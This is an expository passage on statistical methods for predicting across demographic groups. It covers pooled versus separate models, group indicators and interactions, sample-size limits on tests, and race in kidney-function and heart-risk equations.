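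The choice of error measure also matters. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues where the relationships differed, giving the model the group attribute generally improved log loss, which penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to what actually happened. Sensitivity (the share of positive cases the model correctly classifies) and specificity (the same share for negative cases) often moved in opposite directions, so either one alone could make a better model look worse.

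### Why unequal accuracy proves nothing by itself

A difference in a model's accuracy between groups does not show that the relationship differs, because the best attainable accuracy can differ even when the relationship is the same. Suppose that in both groups the risk of an illness is 10% at x = 0 and 50% at x = 1. In group A, 80% of people have x = 0, and in group B, 20% do. Any classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time at x = 0 and 50% of the time at x = 1. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 18% in group A and 42% in group B, even though the same model is optimal for both.

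Equal accuracy across groups also does not show that they follow the same relationship. In the example from Ustun and colleagues, the groups followed opposite patterns, but a pooled classifier could be equally accurate for both, getting half of each group wrong.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out when such gaps should arise. In some diagrams the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease, and in others the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A two-headed arrow connects the group attribute to the inputs or the outcome. This arrow stands for an unmeasured influence that is distributed differently across groups, and the group attribute itself is not a cause in any of the diagrams.

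| Diagram | Direction | Differs between groups | Same in all groups | What explains the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs cause outcome | Inputs | Outcome given inputs | Inputs |
| Outcome shift | Inputs cause outcome | Outcome given inputs | Inputs | Neither inputs nor outcome |
| Label shift | Outcome causes inputs | How common the outcome is | Inputs given outcome | Outcome |
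| Presentation shift | Outcome causes inputs | Inputs given outcome | How common the outcome is | Neither inputs nor outcome |

The last column applies to the best model that doesn't use the group attribute. A variable explains the accuracy gap between groups if giving them the same distribution of that variable would close the gap. An optimal model isn't guaranteed to be equally accurate across groups in any of these diagrams, whether or not it uses the attribute. If it does use the attribute, any gap comes from the distribution of risk scores, because a group with many scores near 50% is harder to classify than one with many near 0% or 100%.

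It is better to compare groups with the same mix of inputs. To examine group B, we weight each case in the whole population by the estimated probability that someone with those inputs belongs to B, which gives the weighted population B's mix of inputs. We then subtract the weighted population's average error from B's. In the illness example, if the groups are equally large, the weighted population has an error rate of 42%, the same as group B, so the difference is zero and there is no sign of a different relationship. In the example with opposite slopes, both groups already have the same mix of inputs, so weighting doesn't change the population's average error. The small group's squared error of 4.24 still exceeds the population's 1.36 by 2.88.

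For a model that doesn't use the group attribute, a nonzero difference is evidence that outcomes depend on the group even among people with the same inputs. A difference of zero is weaker evidence that they don't. Two opposite relationships can produce equal errors, as in the calibration example. And if the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs, the weighted population is almost entirely the group itself, so the difference is near zero whatever the relationships are. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that the comparison can't distinguish a good model from a poor one, since under covariate shift the difference is zero even for an arbitrarily bad pooled model.

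These checks were applied to US census data split by race and ethnicity. In predicting who has public health insurance, the group attribute improved predictions for nearly all groups, and differences in inputs generally did not explain the accuracy gaps. In predicting who earns more than $50,000, the attribute helped less, and differences in inputs explained more of the gaps. So how much the relationship differs between groups can depend on the outcome being predicted.

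### Too little data or a different relationship

A pooled model may predict badly for a small group because the data include few cases from it or because the relationship between the predictors and the outcome is different in that group. Both causes are often present in real data. Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, separated them in a simulation of predicting a trait from genes.

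Each of Kumar and Cui's main datasets had 100,000 synthetic people and 3,000 genetic variants. Some of the people had European ancestry and the rest belonged to one of four other ancestry groups. The trait was the sum of the variants' effects plus noise. Kumar and Cui varied the smaller group's share of the data from 10% to 50%, and the correlation between the two groups' effects from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For each of the 30 combinations, they trained a small neural network in three ways: on both groups together, on each group alone, and on the European group first and then the other group (transfer learning). They measured accuracy by R², the share of the trait's variance that the model explains, and took the median of 40 runs.

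The separate models isolate the effect of too little data. Their accuracy for the smaller group rose with its share and did not depend on the correlation, as expected, since they never use the other group's data. When the groups had equal shares, their R² differed by less than 0.01 between groups, so neither group was inherently harder to predict.

When effects were identical, the pooled model's accuracy differed by less than 0.01 between the groups, even when the smaller group made up only 10% of the data. The gap was at least 0.01 when the smaller group's share was 40% or less and the correlation was 0.8 or less. Underrepresentation therefore harmed the pooled model's predictions for the smaller group only when the relationships also differed. Differences in inputs mattered little, since the pattern was much the same for all four ancestry pairs, even though variant frequencies differ far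 more within some pairs than others.

With equal shares, the pooled model's gap also approached zero, even if the effects were unrelated. That doesn't mean pooling did no harm, because a model that averages two unrelated sets of effects can be equally bad for both groups. Only a comparison with each group's own model would reveal this. (For the smaller group, transfer learning outperformed both alternatives at most settings.)

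Nobody can adjust the correlation in real data, but a model builder can still cut the larger group's training data to the size of the smaller group's and fit a separate model to each. If the larger group's model becomes about as inaccurate as the smaller group's, the smaller group's lack of data could plausibly explain the original gap in accuracy. If it remains much more accurate, the smaller group may be harder to predict from these inputs, though that doesn't prove it needs a different model.

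### Small groups and many comparisons

Tests often miss differences that are large enough to matter for prediction. In the made-up example from the first section, a group's average differed from the shared average by 0.2 standard deviations, and the group's own average predicted better once the group had more than 25 people. But with 25 people, a test at the 5% level would detect that difference only about 17% of the time, and it takes about 196 people to detect it 80% of the time. Between those two sizes, someone who pools whenever the test is not significant will often choose the worse model. Collecting more data from the other groups doesn't help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small group.

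Held-out comparisons of two classifiers have a similar problem, because only the cases on which they disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 10% of cases and one is truly better by one percentage point, detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 7,800 held-out cases from that group alone.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The simplest correction divides 5% by 20 and requires a p-value below 0.25% in each test. In the example above, this raises the required group size from 196 people to about 373. With many groups, such as hundreds of hospitals, one can instead test whether the variance of the groups' departures is zero. Bi and colleagues describe this as a single test for all groups, though it doesn't identify which ones differ.

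Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a limit on how many groups a sample of a given size can check. Their question is whether a classifier that uses the group attributes is more accurate for every group than one that doesn't. With k yes-or-no attributes there are d = 2^k groups, and each has m held-out cases. A test has to distinguish a gain of at least ε in every group from a loss in at least one. For any test, some data distributions exist for which

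false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

For a gain of one percentage point and 50,000 cases, the bound on the error probability stays below 50% only up to three attributes, or eight groups. Even with eight billion cases, about one for each person on Earth, it rises from 13% with 18 attributes to 97% with 19. The paper defines the error probability as the average of the two error rates, but a bound of 97% is possible only for their sum, because a coin toss has an average error of 50%.

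Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened this result and extended it to groups of unequal size and to numerical outcomes. According to their formula, keeping the average of the two error rates at or below 25% for a one-point gain requires at least 11,000 cases per group with two groups, and 22,000 per group with eight. These minimums apply to the worst case, in which the two classifiers disagree about every person. If they disagree about one person in ten, the minimums are about a tenth as large. A test that meets the minimum may still be unreliable.

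Cornelis and colleagues also tried the method on intensive-care records, with four groups defined by age and race. Adding the two attributes to a model that predicts whether a patient stays longer than three days reduced the error rate by 0.3 points overall, but raised it by 2.2 points among the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. At their chosen threshold, a gain of 0.2 points, every possible test has a worst-case error of at least 40%, so no test can reliably determine from these data whether the attributes help or harm. When the model predicted the length of stay as a number, adding the attributes improved predictions for all four groups, and the lower bound on the worst-case error fell below 5%. The smallest gain was 0.0021, just above the threshold of 0.002.

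### Groups found in the same data

These calculations assume that the builder chose the groups before looking at the outcomes. If the groups were found by searching the data, ordinary p-values are too small. Suppose someone tries 20 irrelevant, independent attributes and keeps the one with the largest difference between its groups. Half the time, that difference will exceed 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level, yet in new data it would average zero. Clustering algorithms create the same problem. Bi and colleagues note that these algorithms divide even a homogeneous population into clusters, which then differ on the variables used to separate them.

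The usual remedy is sample splitting. The builder searches one part of the data for groups and must express the result as a fixed rule that assigns any new case to a group, such as "women over 60". The builder then applies the rule to the other part and tests for a difference there. "Honest" decision trees similarly use one subsample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects within each leaf. If the search produces several candidate groups, the tests on the second part must still correct for their number.

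Splitting leaves less data for both steps, and a rare group may hardly appear in one of the parts. Other methods use all the data and correct for the search. Selective inference calculates how large a difference to expect by chance, given that the algorithm picked these groups. Bi and colleagues caution that its guarantees hold only for the algorithm and data model behind the calculation, and that it can also lose power. Another method uses the bootstrap to estimate how much the search has exaggerated the largest effect, then subtracts that amount.

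## Adding features: group indicators, interactions and missing variables

If tests suggest that groups follow different relationships, the smallest remedy is to keep one model for all groups and add inputs to it. These can be the group attribute, products of that attribute and other inputs, or a new measurement that accounts for the difference.

### Group indicators

A group indicator g is an input that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. (K groups need only K − 1 indicators, because a case with zeros for all of them belongs to the remaining group.) In the linear model

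f(x, g) = a + bx + cg

the line is a + bx when g is 0 and (a + c) + bx when g is 1. The two lines are parallel, and c is the vertical distance between them. This is all a model needs if the groups differ by a constant. In the Simpson's paradox table, where f_A(x) = x + 5 and f_B(x) = x − 3, a regression with an indicator for group B finds a = 5, b = 1 and c = −8 and fits all six cases exactly.

Adding a group indicator does not improve predictions for the 900 cases with a slope of +1 or the 100 with a slope of −1. Both groups have the same average outcome, so the indicator's coefficient, c, is zero. The shared slope stays at 0.8, and the small group's excess error stays at 3.24.

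Ustun and colleagues show the same failure for classifiers, using the pattern from Dwork and colleagues' proof, in which the outcome is positive when x and g differ. This pattern is called exclusive or. Let g be 0 in group A and 1 in group B. A linear classifier predicts a positive outcome when the score a + bx + cg is above zero. To be right about every case, it would need

- a < 0 (group A, x = 0)
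- a + b > 0 (group A, x = 1)
- a + c > 0 (group B, x = 0)
- a + b + c < 0 (group B, x = 1)

Adding the first and last lines gives 2a + b + c < 0, and adding the middle two gives 2a + b + c > 0. No numbers satisfy both. Including the product x × g as a feature solves the problem. The score −1 + 2x + 2g − 4xg equals −1, 1, 1 and −1 for the four combinations, in the order above.

Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds its terms on the log-odds scale, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An indicator therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone in the group. A factor of 2 raises a risk of 1% to about 2% and a risk of 50% to about 67%.

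### Interaction terms

A full set of interactions multiplies every input by every group indicator. With m inputs and K groups, as Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, count them, the model has m slopes for a base group, K intercepts and m(K − 1) interaction coefficients. The total is

m + K + m(K − 1) = K(m + 1)

which is exactly the number of coefficients in K separate regressions, each with m slopes and an intercept.

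A pooled model with a full set of interactions also makes the same predictions as separate models, as in Gould's example with two groups. Each interaction coefficient can take any value, so each group's line can vary independently. The total squared error is the sum of the groups' squared errors, so minimising the total also minimises each group's error. The same argument applies to logistic regression, but it fails when a penalty links the groups' coefficients, as in penalised interaction models designed to share information between groups.

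A regression with all interactions needs as much data as separate models do. With 50 inputs and ten hospitals, a pooled regression has 51 coefficients, one with hospital indicators has 60, and one with all interactions has 510.

Smolyak and colleagues used a simulation to compare a single model with a group indicator to separate models for each group. The large group had 300 cases, the small one had 100, and there were 30 inputs. Seven inputs had an effect of 1 in both groups, three had an effect of 1 in the large group and 3 in the small one, and the other 20 had no effect. The indicator model predicted poorly for the small group. Separate models did well for the large group, but the lack of data hurt their predictions for the small one.

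A rough calculation shows why the indicator failed. If the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, and we ignore the penalty that the simulation applied to all the models, the weighted-average formula gives 1.5 for each of the three slopes that differ between the groups. Each is 1.5 away from the small group's true slope, which adds 3 × 1.5² = 6.75 to that group's squared error, compared with a noise variance of 1. Enlarging the large group pulls the shared slopes towards 1 and increases the small group's error, as Smolyak and colleagues also found.

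A builder who knows which input behaves differently can add just that one interaction, at a cost of one coefficient per additional group.

### Measuring the cause of the difference

Sometimes a group label is only a proxy for an unmeasured variable. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 units per milligram in carriers of a gene variant and by 1 unit in everyone else. Of two equally large groups, 80% of group A and 20% of group B carry the variant. The average effect per milligram is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 units in group A and 1.2 in group B, so the groups follow different relationships.

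| Inputs, with their interactions | Predicted effect of dose x | Average squared error, noise aside |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1.5x | 0.25x² |
| Dose and group | 1.8x in A, 1.2x in B | 0.16x² |
| Dose and carrier status | 2x in carriers, x in others | 0 |

Once the model has carrier status, the group label adds nothing. The model also outperforms separate models for A and B, because those give carriers and non-carriers in the same group the same prediction. In general, a measured variable z makes the label unnecessary if

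E[Y | x, z, g] = E[Y | x, z]

that is, if cases with the same x and z have the same expected outcome in every group.

A poor measurement can easily break the condition. If the genetic test gives the wrong result for 10% of people in both groups, someone who tests positive has a 97% chance of carrying the variant in group A but only a 69% chance in group B. The group label then becomes useful again, even though the drug works the same way in both groups.

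### How trees form interactions

A decision tree needs no product terms, because it can split the cases by group and then by x. Whether it finds those splits depends on the training procedure. Most procedures choose one split at a time, taking whichever reduces the squared error most. Splitting n cases into parts of size n_L and n_R reduces it by

(n_L × n_R / n) × (difference between the parts' average outcomes)²

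A tree can fit the earlier 900 and 100 cases with opposite slopes exactly in three splits if x is either −1 or +1, half of each group has each value, and there is no noise. The squared errors around the overall average add up to 1,000. Splitting by group first doesn't reduce this total, because both groups have an average outcome of zero. Splitting by x reduces it by 250 × 1.6² = 640. Each half then contains 450 cases from the large group and 50 from the small one, with outcomes that differ by 2, so splitting each half by group reduces the total by another 45 × 4 = 180 per half.

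The gain from finding a small group's relationship is roughly proportional to the group's size. With 10 cases instead of 100, splitting each half by group would gain only about 20. Any input that divides a half evenly and shifts the outcome by slightly more than 0.4 would gain more, so the tree would split on that input first. Each such split also spreads the small group over more branches, until no branch has enough of its members to meet the usual minimum leaf size. If the two groups are equally large, splitting first on either x or the group gains nothing, so a procedure that stops when no single split helps would make no splits.

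Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. If every tree has only one split, the sum is a function of x plus a function of g, so it has the same limitation as the indicator model no matter how many trees the builder adds. Trees with two levels of splits can represent opposite slopes, and later trees can reduce the error by fitting them, since the small group's errors stay large. But builders usually stop adding trees when the overall error on held-out data stops falling, and a group that makes up 1% of cases barely affects that error.

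### When group attributes make predictions worse

A model fitted to minimise training error can't have a higher total after gaining an input, because it could always ignore it. A single group can still lose. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, therefore propose two conditions for using group attributes. Let h₀ be a generic model trained without the attributes, h_g the model with attributes when it treats a case as a member of group g, and R_g the error rate within group g. Then every group g should satisfy

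R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every other group g′

The first condition, rationality, means that a group does at least as well with its own predictions as it would with the generic model's. The second, envy-freeness, means that it does at least as well as it would with another group's predictions. If either fails, members of the group would on average get better predictions by withholding or misreporting their attributes. Checking both conditions requires only one extra model, the generic one.

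The example is a logistic regression that screens 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The table compares training error with and without indicators for sex and age band.

| Group | Patients | Error without indicators | Error with indicators | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
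| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

The losses are small in absolute terms, about one man under 30 and three women over 60. But they occurred on the training data, where one would expect added inputs to help most.

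One cause is that, with separate indicators for sex and age, being young shifts the score by the same amount for men and women. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the harm with an invented dataset in which all 25 young men and all 25 old women have a positive outcome, while all 24 young women and all 27 old men have a negative one. The generic model predicts a negative outcome for everyone and makes 50 errors. The best linear model with the two indicators makes 24 errors, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the generic model classified correctly. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as before, but between two attributes instead of an attribute and an input. An indicator for each combination of sex and age would remove these errors.

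On test data, the sleep-apnea model with indicators had an error rate of 34.2%, one point worse than the generic model. No group did better than with the generic model, and the group harmed most did 9.6 points worse. With an indicator for each combination of sex and age, the error rate was 33.8%, still slightly worse than the generic model. Separate models reduced the error rate to 26.2%, but results for individual groups ranged from 21.7 points better to 7.8 points worse.

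In four of six medical datasets, logistic regression with simple indicators significantly violated at least one condition, judged by error rate. Some of these violations may be false positives, because six groups require 36 comparisons, and at the 10% level used here, three or four would be significant by chance if no group truly gained or lost. The same difficulty arose in Cornelis and colleagues' 2025 intensive-care study, where one group appeared to lose but no test could confirm it.

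Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained random forests, which average many trees grown on random resamples of the data and could have formed the interactions themselves. On six of seven datasets, separate forests had a lower test error than one forest with simple indicators. For patients with acute kidney injury, the indicators increased the error slightly, while separate forests reduced it by 7.8 points and helped all six groups. This fits the idea that trees miss the relationships of small groups, but the way the data were prepared may also have affected the results. The paper describes balancing the outcomes within groups before it describes splitting the data into training and test sets. If the balancing came first and copied patients, copies of the same patient may have ended up in both sets, which would make the test error misleadingly low for models that can memorise a small group.

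### Race in kidney-function equations

Group indicators, especially for race, are more controversial in medicine than in most fields. One dispute concerns the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

The widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation came from a regression of log GFR on log creatinine, age, sex and race. It multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients because Black participants had more creatinine in their blood at the same measured GFR. On the log scale, this multiplier is a group indicator, which changes the intercept but none of the slopes. Sex also changed the coefficient for low creatinine levels, so it entered through an interaction as well. In a later study, Kaiser Permanente (2021)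 reported a 10.7% difference in creatinine after accounting for age, sex and measured kidney function.

Critics objected that race is a social category that covers very different people, and that raising the estimate makes kidney disease look milder in Black patients. In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended removing race from the equation. The equation's developers tested two ways of doing so on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in ml per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, with a plus sign for overestimates.

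| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 equation, race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the factor put all of the error on Black patients. Refitting the model split the error between the groups, but the gap stayed at about 7.6 units. Changing the share of Black participants in the fitting data moved error from one group to the other, again without changing the gap. One would expect this from a pooled model with a single intercept.

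The gap is modest compared with the equation's other errors. In all three versions, at least 85% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured value in both groups, but at a GFR of 60, an estimate within that range can still be off by 18 units either way. Removing race therefore reduces average accuracy somewhat but doesn't change how rough the estimate is for any one patient.

An earlier analysis suggested that removing the race factor made the 2009 equation more accurate for Black patients with a measured GFR below 45. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* (2021) attributes that result to how the patients were selected. Patients chosen for a low measured GFR tend to have estimates above that value because the two never agree exactly, and the equation also overestimated GFR in non-Black patients chosen this way. Among Black patients selected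 instead for an estimated GFR below 45, the equation with the race factor showed no bias.

Adding a second measurement, cystatin C, helps more than either keeping or dropping race. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys, as with creatinine, filter from the blood. When an equation uses both markers, the fitted race factor shrinks from 1.159 to 1.080. Without race, the two-marker equation is more accurate than the creatinine equation, and its errors differ less between groups. A meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024), found that equations using both markers had the same average bias of 1.8 units in Black and non-Black participants, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain.

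Researchers have also begun to identify what the race factor stood for. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* (2025) links higher creatinine to gene variants that are more common in people with African ancestry. If these variants explain much of the difference, a model could use them instead of race, as with carrier status in the drug example. Patients without the variants would then no longer receive an adjustment meant for people who have them.

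### Sex and race in heart-risk equations

US doctors long estimated the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which, despite their name, had separate versions by sex and race. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations have separate versions for women and men but leave out race, so coefficients can differ only by sex. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (2026), the inputs include age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and estimated GFR. An expanded version can add HbA1c, a urine test and an index of deprivation in the patient's area.

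The new PREVENT equations drop race but have not performed worse than the older ones. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, found that PREVENT outperformed the older equations for heart attack and stroke in 361,778 primary care patients, both overall and within racial and ethnic groups. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found that PREVENT was better calibrated and ranked patients better in data representing 172.9 million people.

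These comparisons don't isolate the effect of leaving out race. PREVENT also uses newer data and more inputs, and its developers fitted it to more than three million people, according to *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*. They developed it partly because the older equations might overestimate risk. A fair test of leaving out race would fit the same model to the same data with and without it.

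A model can perform well overall even when one relationship doesn't fit everybody. Asian participants made up only 3% of PREVENT's development data, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (2026), so they had little influence on the fit. In 542,848 adults, *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026) found that PREVENT was well calibrated for Asian people as a whole but that its performance varied among individual Asian groups, and called for more tailored models.

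The switch affects treatment. In one primary care population, *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (2025) found an average ten-year risk of 3.6% under PREVENT and 7.5% under the older equations. The scores fell most for older, male and Black patients, and Black patients were among those with the largest relative drop in recommendations for cholesterol-lowering statins. People could avoid unnecessary treatment or miss useful treatment, depending on which equation is closer to the true risk in each group.

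Some developers have deliberately kept race as a predictor. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports cardiovascular events in 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients. The fitted race term multiplied the odds by 1.12. The paper estimates that removing it would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points, though an odds ratio of 1.12 can change a risk by at most 2.8 points. The model's other inputs seem to account for most of the 15-point gap between the groups. The paper also argues that area deprivation is a poor substitute for race, because an area's average can be wrong for an individual patient.

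### When one group's data is less reliable

The best argument for including race may be that it can correct for differences in data quality between groups, rather than that it captures biology. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease raises a person's risk, but it helps prediction only if it is recorded. Black participants were less likely to know their family history and less likely to report a positive one, even though their cancer rates were higher.

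Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one with an indicator for Black participants and a single interaction, between race and family history. Multiplying the fitted odds ratios gives each group's odds of cancer within ten years relative to White participants with no recorded family history, with other inputs equal.

| | No recorded family history | Recorded family history |
|---|---|---|
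| White participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A recorded history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and by 2% for Black participants. In the model without race, it raised the odds by 26% for everyone. A race indicator alone would have raised the odds for Black participants by the same factor whether or not they had a recorded history, so capturing the difference in its effect required an interaction between race and history.

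The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and the adjusted model was better calibrated for both. Ranking barely improved. Among Black participants, the chance that the model ranked a random person who developed cancer above a random person who did not rose from 60.8% to 61.1%. The effect on screening would be larger. Of the half of people with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the model without race and 74.4% were Black under the adjusted model.

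Missing records may not explain the whole difference. Suppose family history multiplies the risk by 1.8, 12% of people have it, and the records miss half of them. Only about 6% of people without a recorded history would actually have one, so the apparent ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.7, still far above 1.02. False reports, or some other difference between the groups, probably contribute too. Zink and colleagues found similar results after controlling for education, income and insurance, and they acknowledge that other statistical effects may play a part. The interaction is useful for prediction whatever the cause, but if missing records are the cause, improving them would address the problem more directly.

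Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence for cancer that returns after surgery. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, their study of 4,230 patients, adding race and ethnicity as predictors improved predictions for patients from racial and ethnic minorities.

But including race doesn't always help the patients it is meant to help. Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, using a logistic regression with indicators for sex and race. The indicators reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points and the rate for white men by 8.1, but increased it by 2.7 for Black men. Men in the "other" racial category would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race. Using the model without the indicators for the two groups of men who did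 worse would have removed their losses without affecting anyone else. The researchers also warn that a race term can make a social cause of illness look like a fixed trait, and so discourage people from addressing it. They recommend including race only where there is evidence that it helps, but still collecting it to check accuracy by group.

A race term can also do harm when the outcome is recorded unevenly. If doctors miss more cancers in Black patients, a model with a race indicator can wrongly predict a lower risk of cancer for them. Held-out data with the same missing diagnoses would make that model look more accurate, so testing it separately on each group would not reveal the error.

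## Fitting a separate model for each group

A regression that includes every interaction with group makes the same predictions as a separate regression for each group. With any other learning method, a builder can get the same flexibility by splitting the training data by group, fitting one model to each part, and using each group's model to predict its new cases. Dwork and colleagues call such models decoupled. The published version of their paper, *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (2018), describes the result as a single classifier that branches on the group attribute.

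Fitting a separate model for each group removes the bias that pooling adds, because cases from other groups no longer pull the group's model away from f_g. A straight line will still be biased if f_g is curved. But each model has higher variance than a pooled model because it uses only its own group's cases.

### The break-even point

Suppose 900 cases follow a slope of 1.0 and n cases follow a slope of 0.8. In both groups, the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and outcomes scatter around the line with a variance of 4. For simplicity, the models have no intercept, so each estimates only a slope. A model's excess error on a group is then the squared difference between its slope and the group's true slope.

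The small group's own slope has no bias and a variance of 4/n. The pooled slope has a variance of only 4/(900 + n), but on average it lies 0.2 × 900/(900 + n) above the small group's true slope. The small group's expected excess errors are therefore

separate: 4 / n

pooled: (0.2 × 900 / (900 + n))² + 4 / (900 + n)

| Cases in the small group | Squared bias, pooled | Variance, pooled | Excess error, pooled | Excess error, separate |
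|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 900 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Setting the two errors equal and simplifying gives the break-even point, with N as the size of the other group:

(difference in slopes)² = noise variance × (1/n + 1/N)

Here 0.04 = 4 × (1/n + 1/900), so n is 112.5 and separate fitting is better with 113 or more cases. The right side of the formula is the variance of the estimated difference between the two slopes. Separate fitting is therefore better when the true difference is larger than one standard error of its estimate. A significance test at the 5% level is stricter, since it requires an estimated difference of about two standard errors.

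Swapping n and N leaves the formula unchanged, so the large group breaks even at the same point. With 100 cases in the small group, the large group's excess error is 0.00440 with pooled fitting and 0.00444 with separate fitting. In this simple setting, separate fitting helps both groups or neither, although the choice affects the small group's error far more.

Adding inputs raises the break-even point sharply. Suppose the model has k independent inputs and only one of them has a different effect in the two groups, again by 0.2. Each additional coefficient adds variance to the separate models without removing any bias, which multiplies the noise variance in the formula by roughly k. With two inputs, separate fitting predicts better from about 257 cases, and with five from about 1,125. With ten, it never predicts better while the other group has 900 cases, because 4 × 10/900 already exceeds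 0.04. Smolyak and colleagues' small group had this problem, with 100 cases for 30 inputs.

### Choosing the group models together

Separate classifiers can give positive answers at different rates, which matters when those answers determine who gets a loan. Dwork and colleagues therefore divide the work into two steps. The first step trains several candidate classifiers on each group's data, one for every possible number of positive answers. In practice, one scoring model per group is enough, since each cutoff on the score gives a different candidate. The second step tries every combination of one candidate per group and keeps the combination with the lowest joint loss. The builder must specify this loss, which can count errors, differences between groups, or both.

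As a made-up example, a lender has records of 100 past borrowers in each of two groups. In group A 50 of them repaid, and in group B 30 did. The candidates make these errors:

| Applicants approved | Errors in group A | Errors in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 12 |
| 40 | 12 | 16 |
| 50 | 10 | 24 |

If the loss counts only errors, the best choice is to approve 50 applicants in A and 30 in B, with 22 errors. Suppose the lender also adds one point to the loss for each approval by which the groups differ. The loss for the first choice is then 22 + 20 = 42, and approving 40 in each group is better, with 28 errors and no gap. The lender can see before deciding that equal approvals lead to six more errors.

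The procedure needs to keep only the candidate with the fewest errors for each number of approvals. Approvals minus repayers equals wrongful approvals minus wrongful rejections. Since the number of repayers is constant, candidates with the same number of approvals also have the same difference between the two kinds of error, so the one with the fewest errors overall has the fewest of each kind. Dwork and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the combination with the lowest joint loss on the training data if the first step finds the most accurate candidates and the joint loss never falls when a group's errors rise while its number of positives stays the same.

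The second condition rules out some losses that look fair. Let e₁ and e₂ be two groups' error rates, and take

(1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|

With λ = 0.75 and error rates of 10% in the first group and 30% in the second, the loss is 0.25. Raising the first group's error rate to 30% reduces the loss to 0.15, although neither group benefits. This can happen whenever λ is above 1/2. At 1/2, the loss equals the error rate of the worse-off group, which is sensible to minimise. Dwork and colleagues compare choosing a larger λ to deliberately misteaching stronger students to close a gap in results.

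The search requires much more computation as the number of groups grows. With 1,000 cases per group, two groups have about a million combinations and ten have about 10³⁰. No search is needed if the builder fixes the number of positives per group in advance.

### Experiments on 47 datasets

In the same work, Dwork and colleagues tested decoupling on public datasets with at most 20 inputs. They list 47 datasets, though they also give the number as 45. None had a designated sensitive attribute, so they used the first yes-or-no feature with at least 100 cases for each answer. Some of these features are real group attributes, such as sex, but others, such as "top-left-square" and "white_king_row", describe positions in board games.

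Dwork and colleagues compared three linear regressions on each dataset, scoring them by the average of the two groups' squared errors on held-out cases. One had no access to the group attribute, one had it as an ordinary input, and the third was decoupled. In the decoupled version, each group's regression could also use the other group's cases at a reduced weight, a form of transfer learning, so the models were not fully separate. They plot the results without counting gains and losses, but write that decoupling improved performance on many datasets and reduced it much less often.

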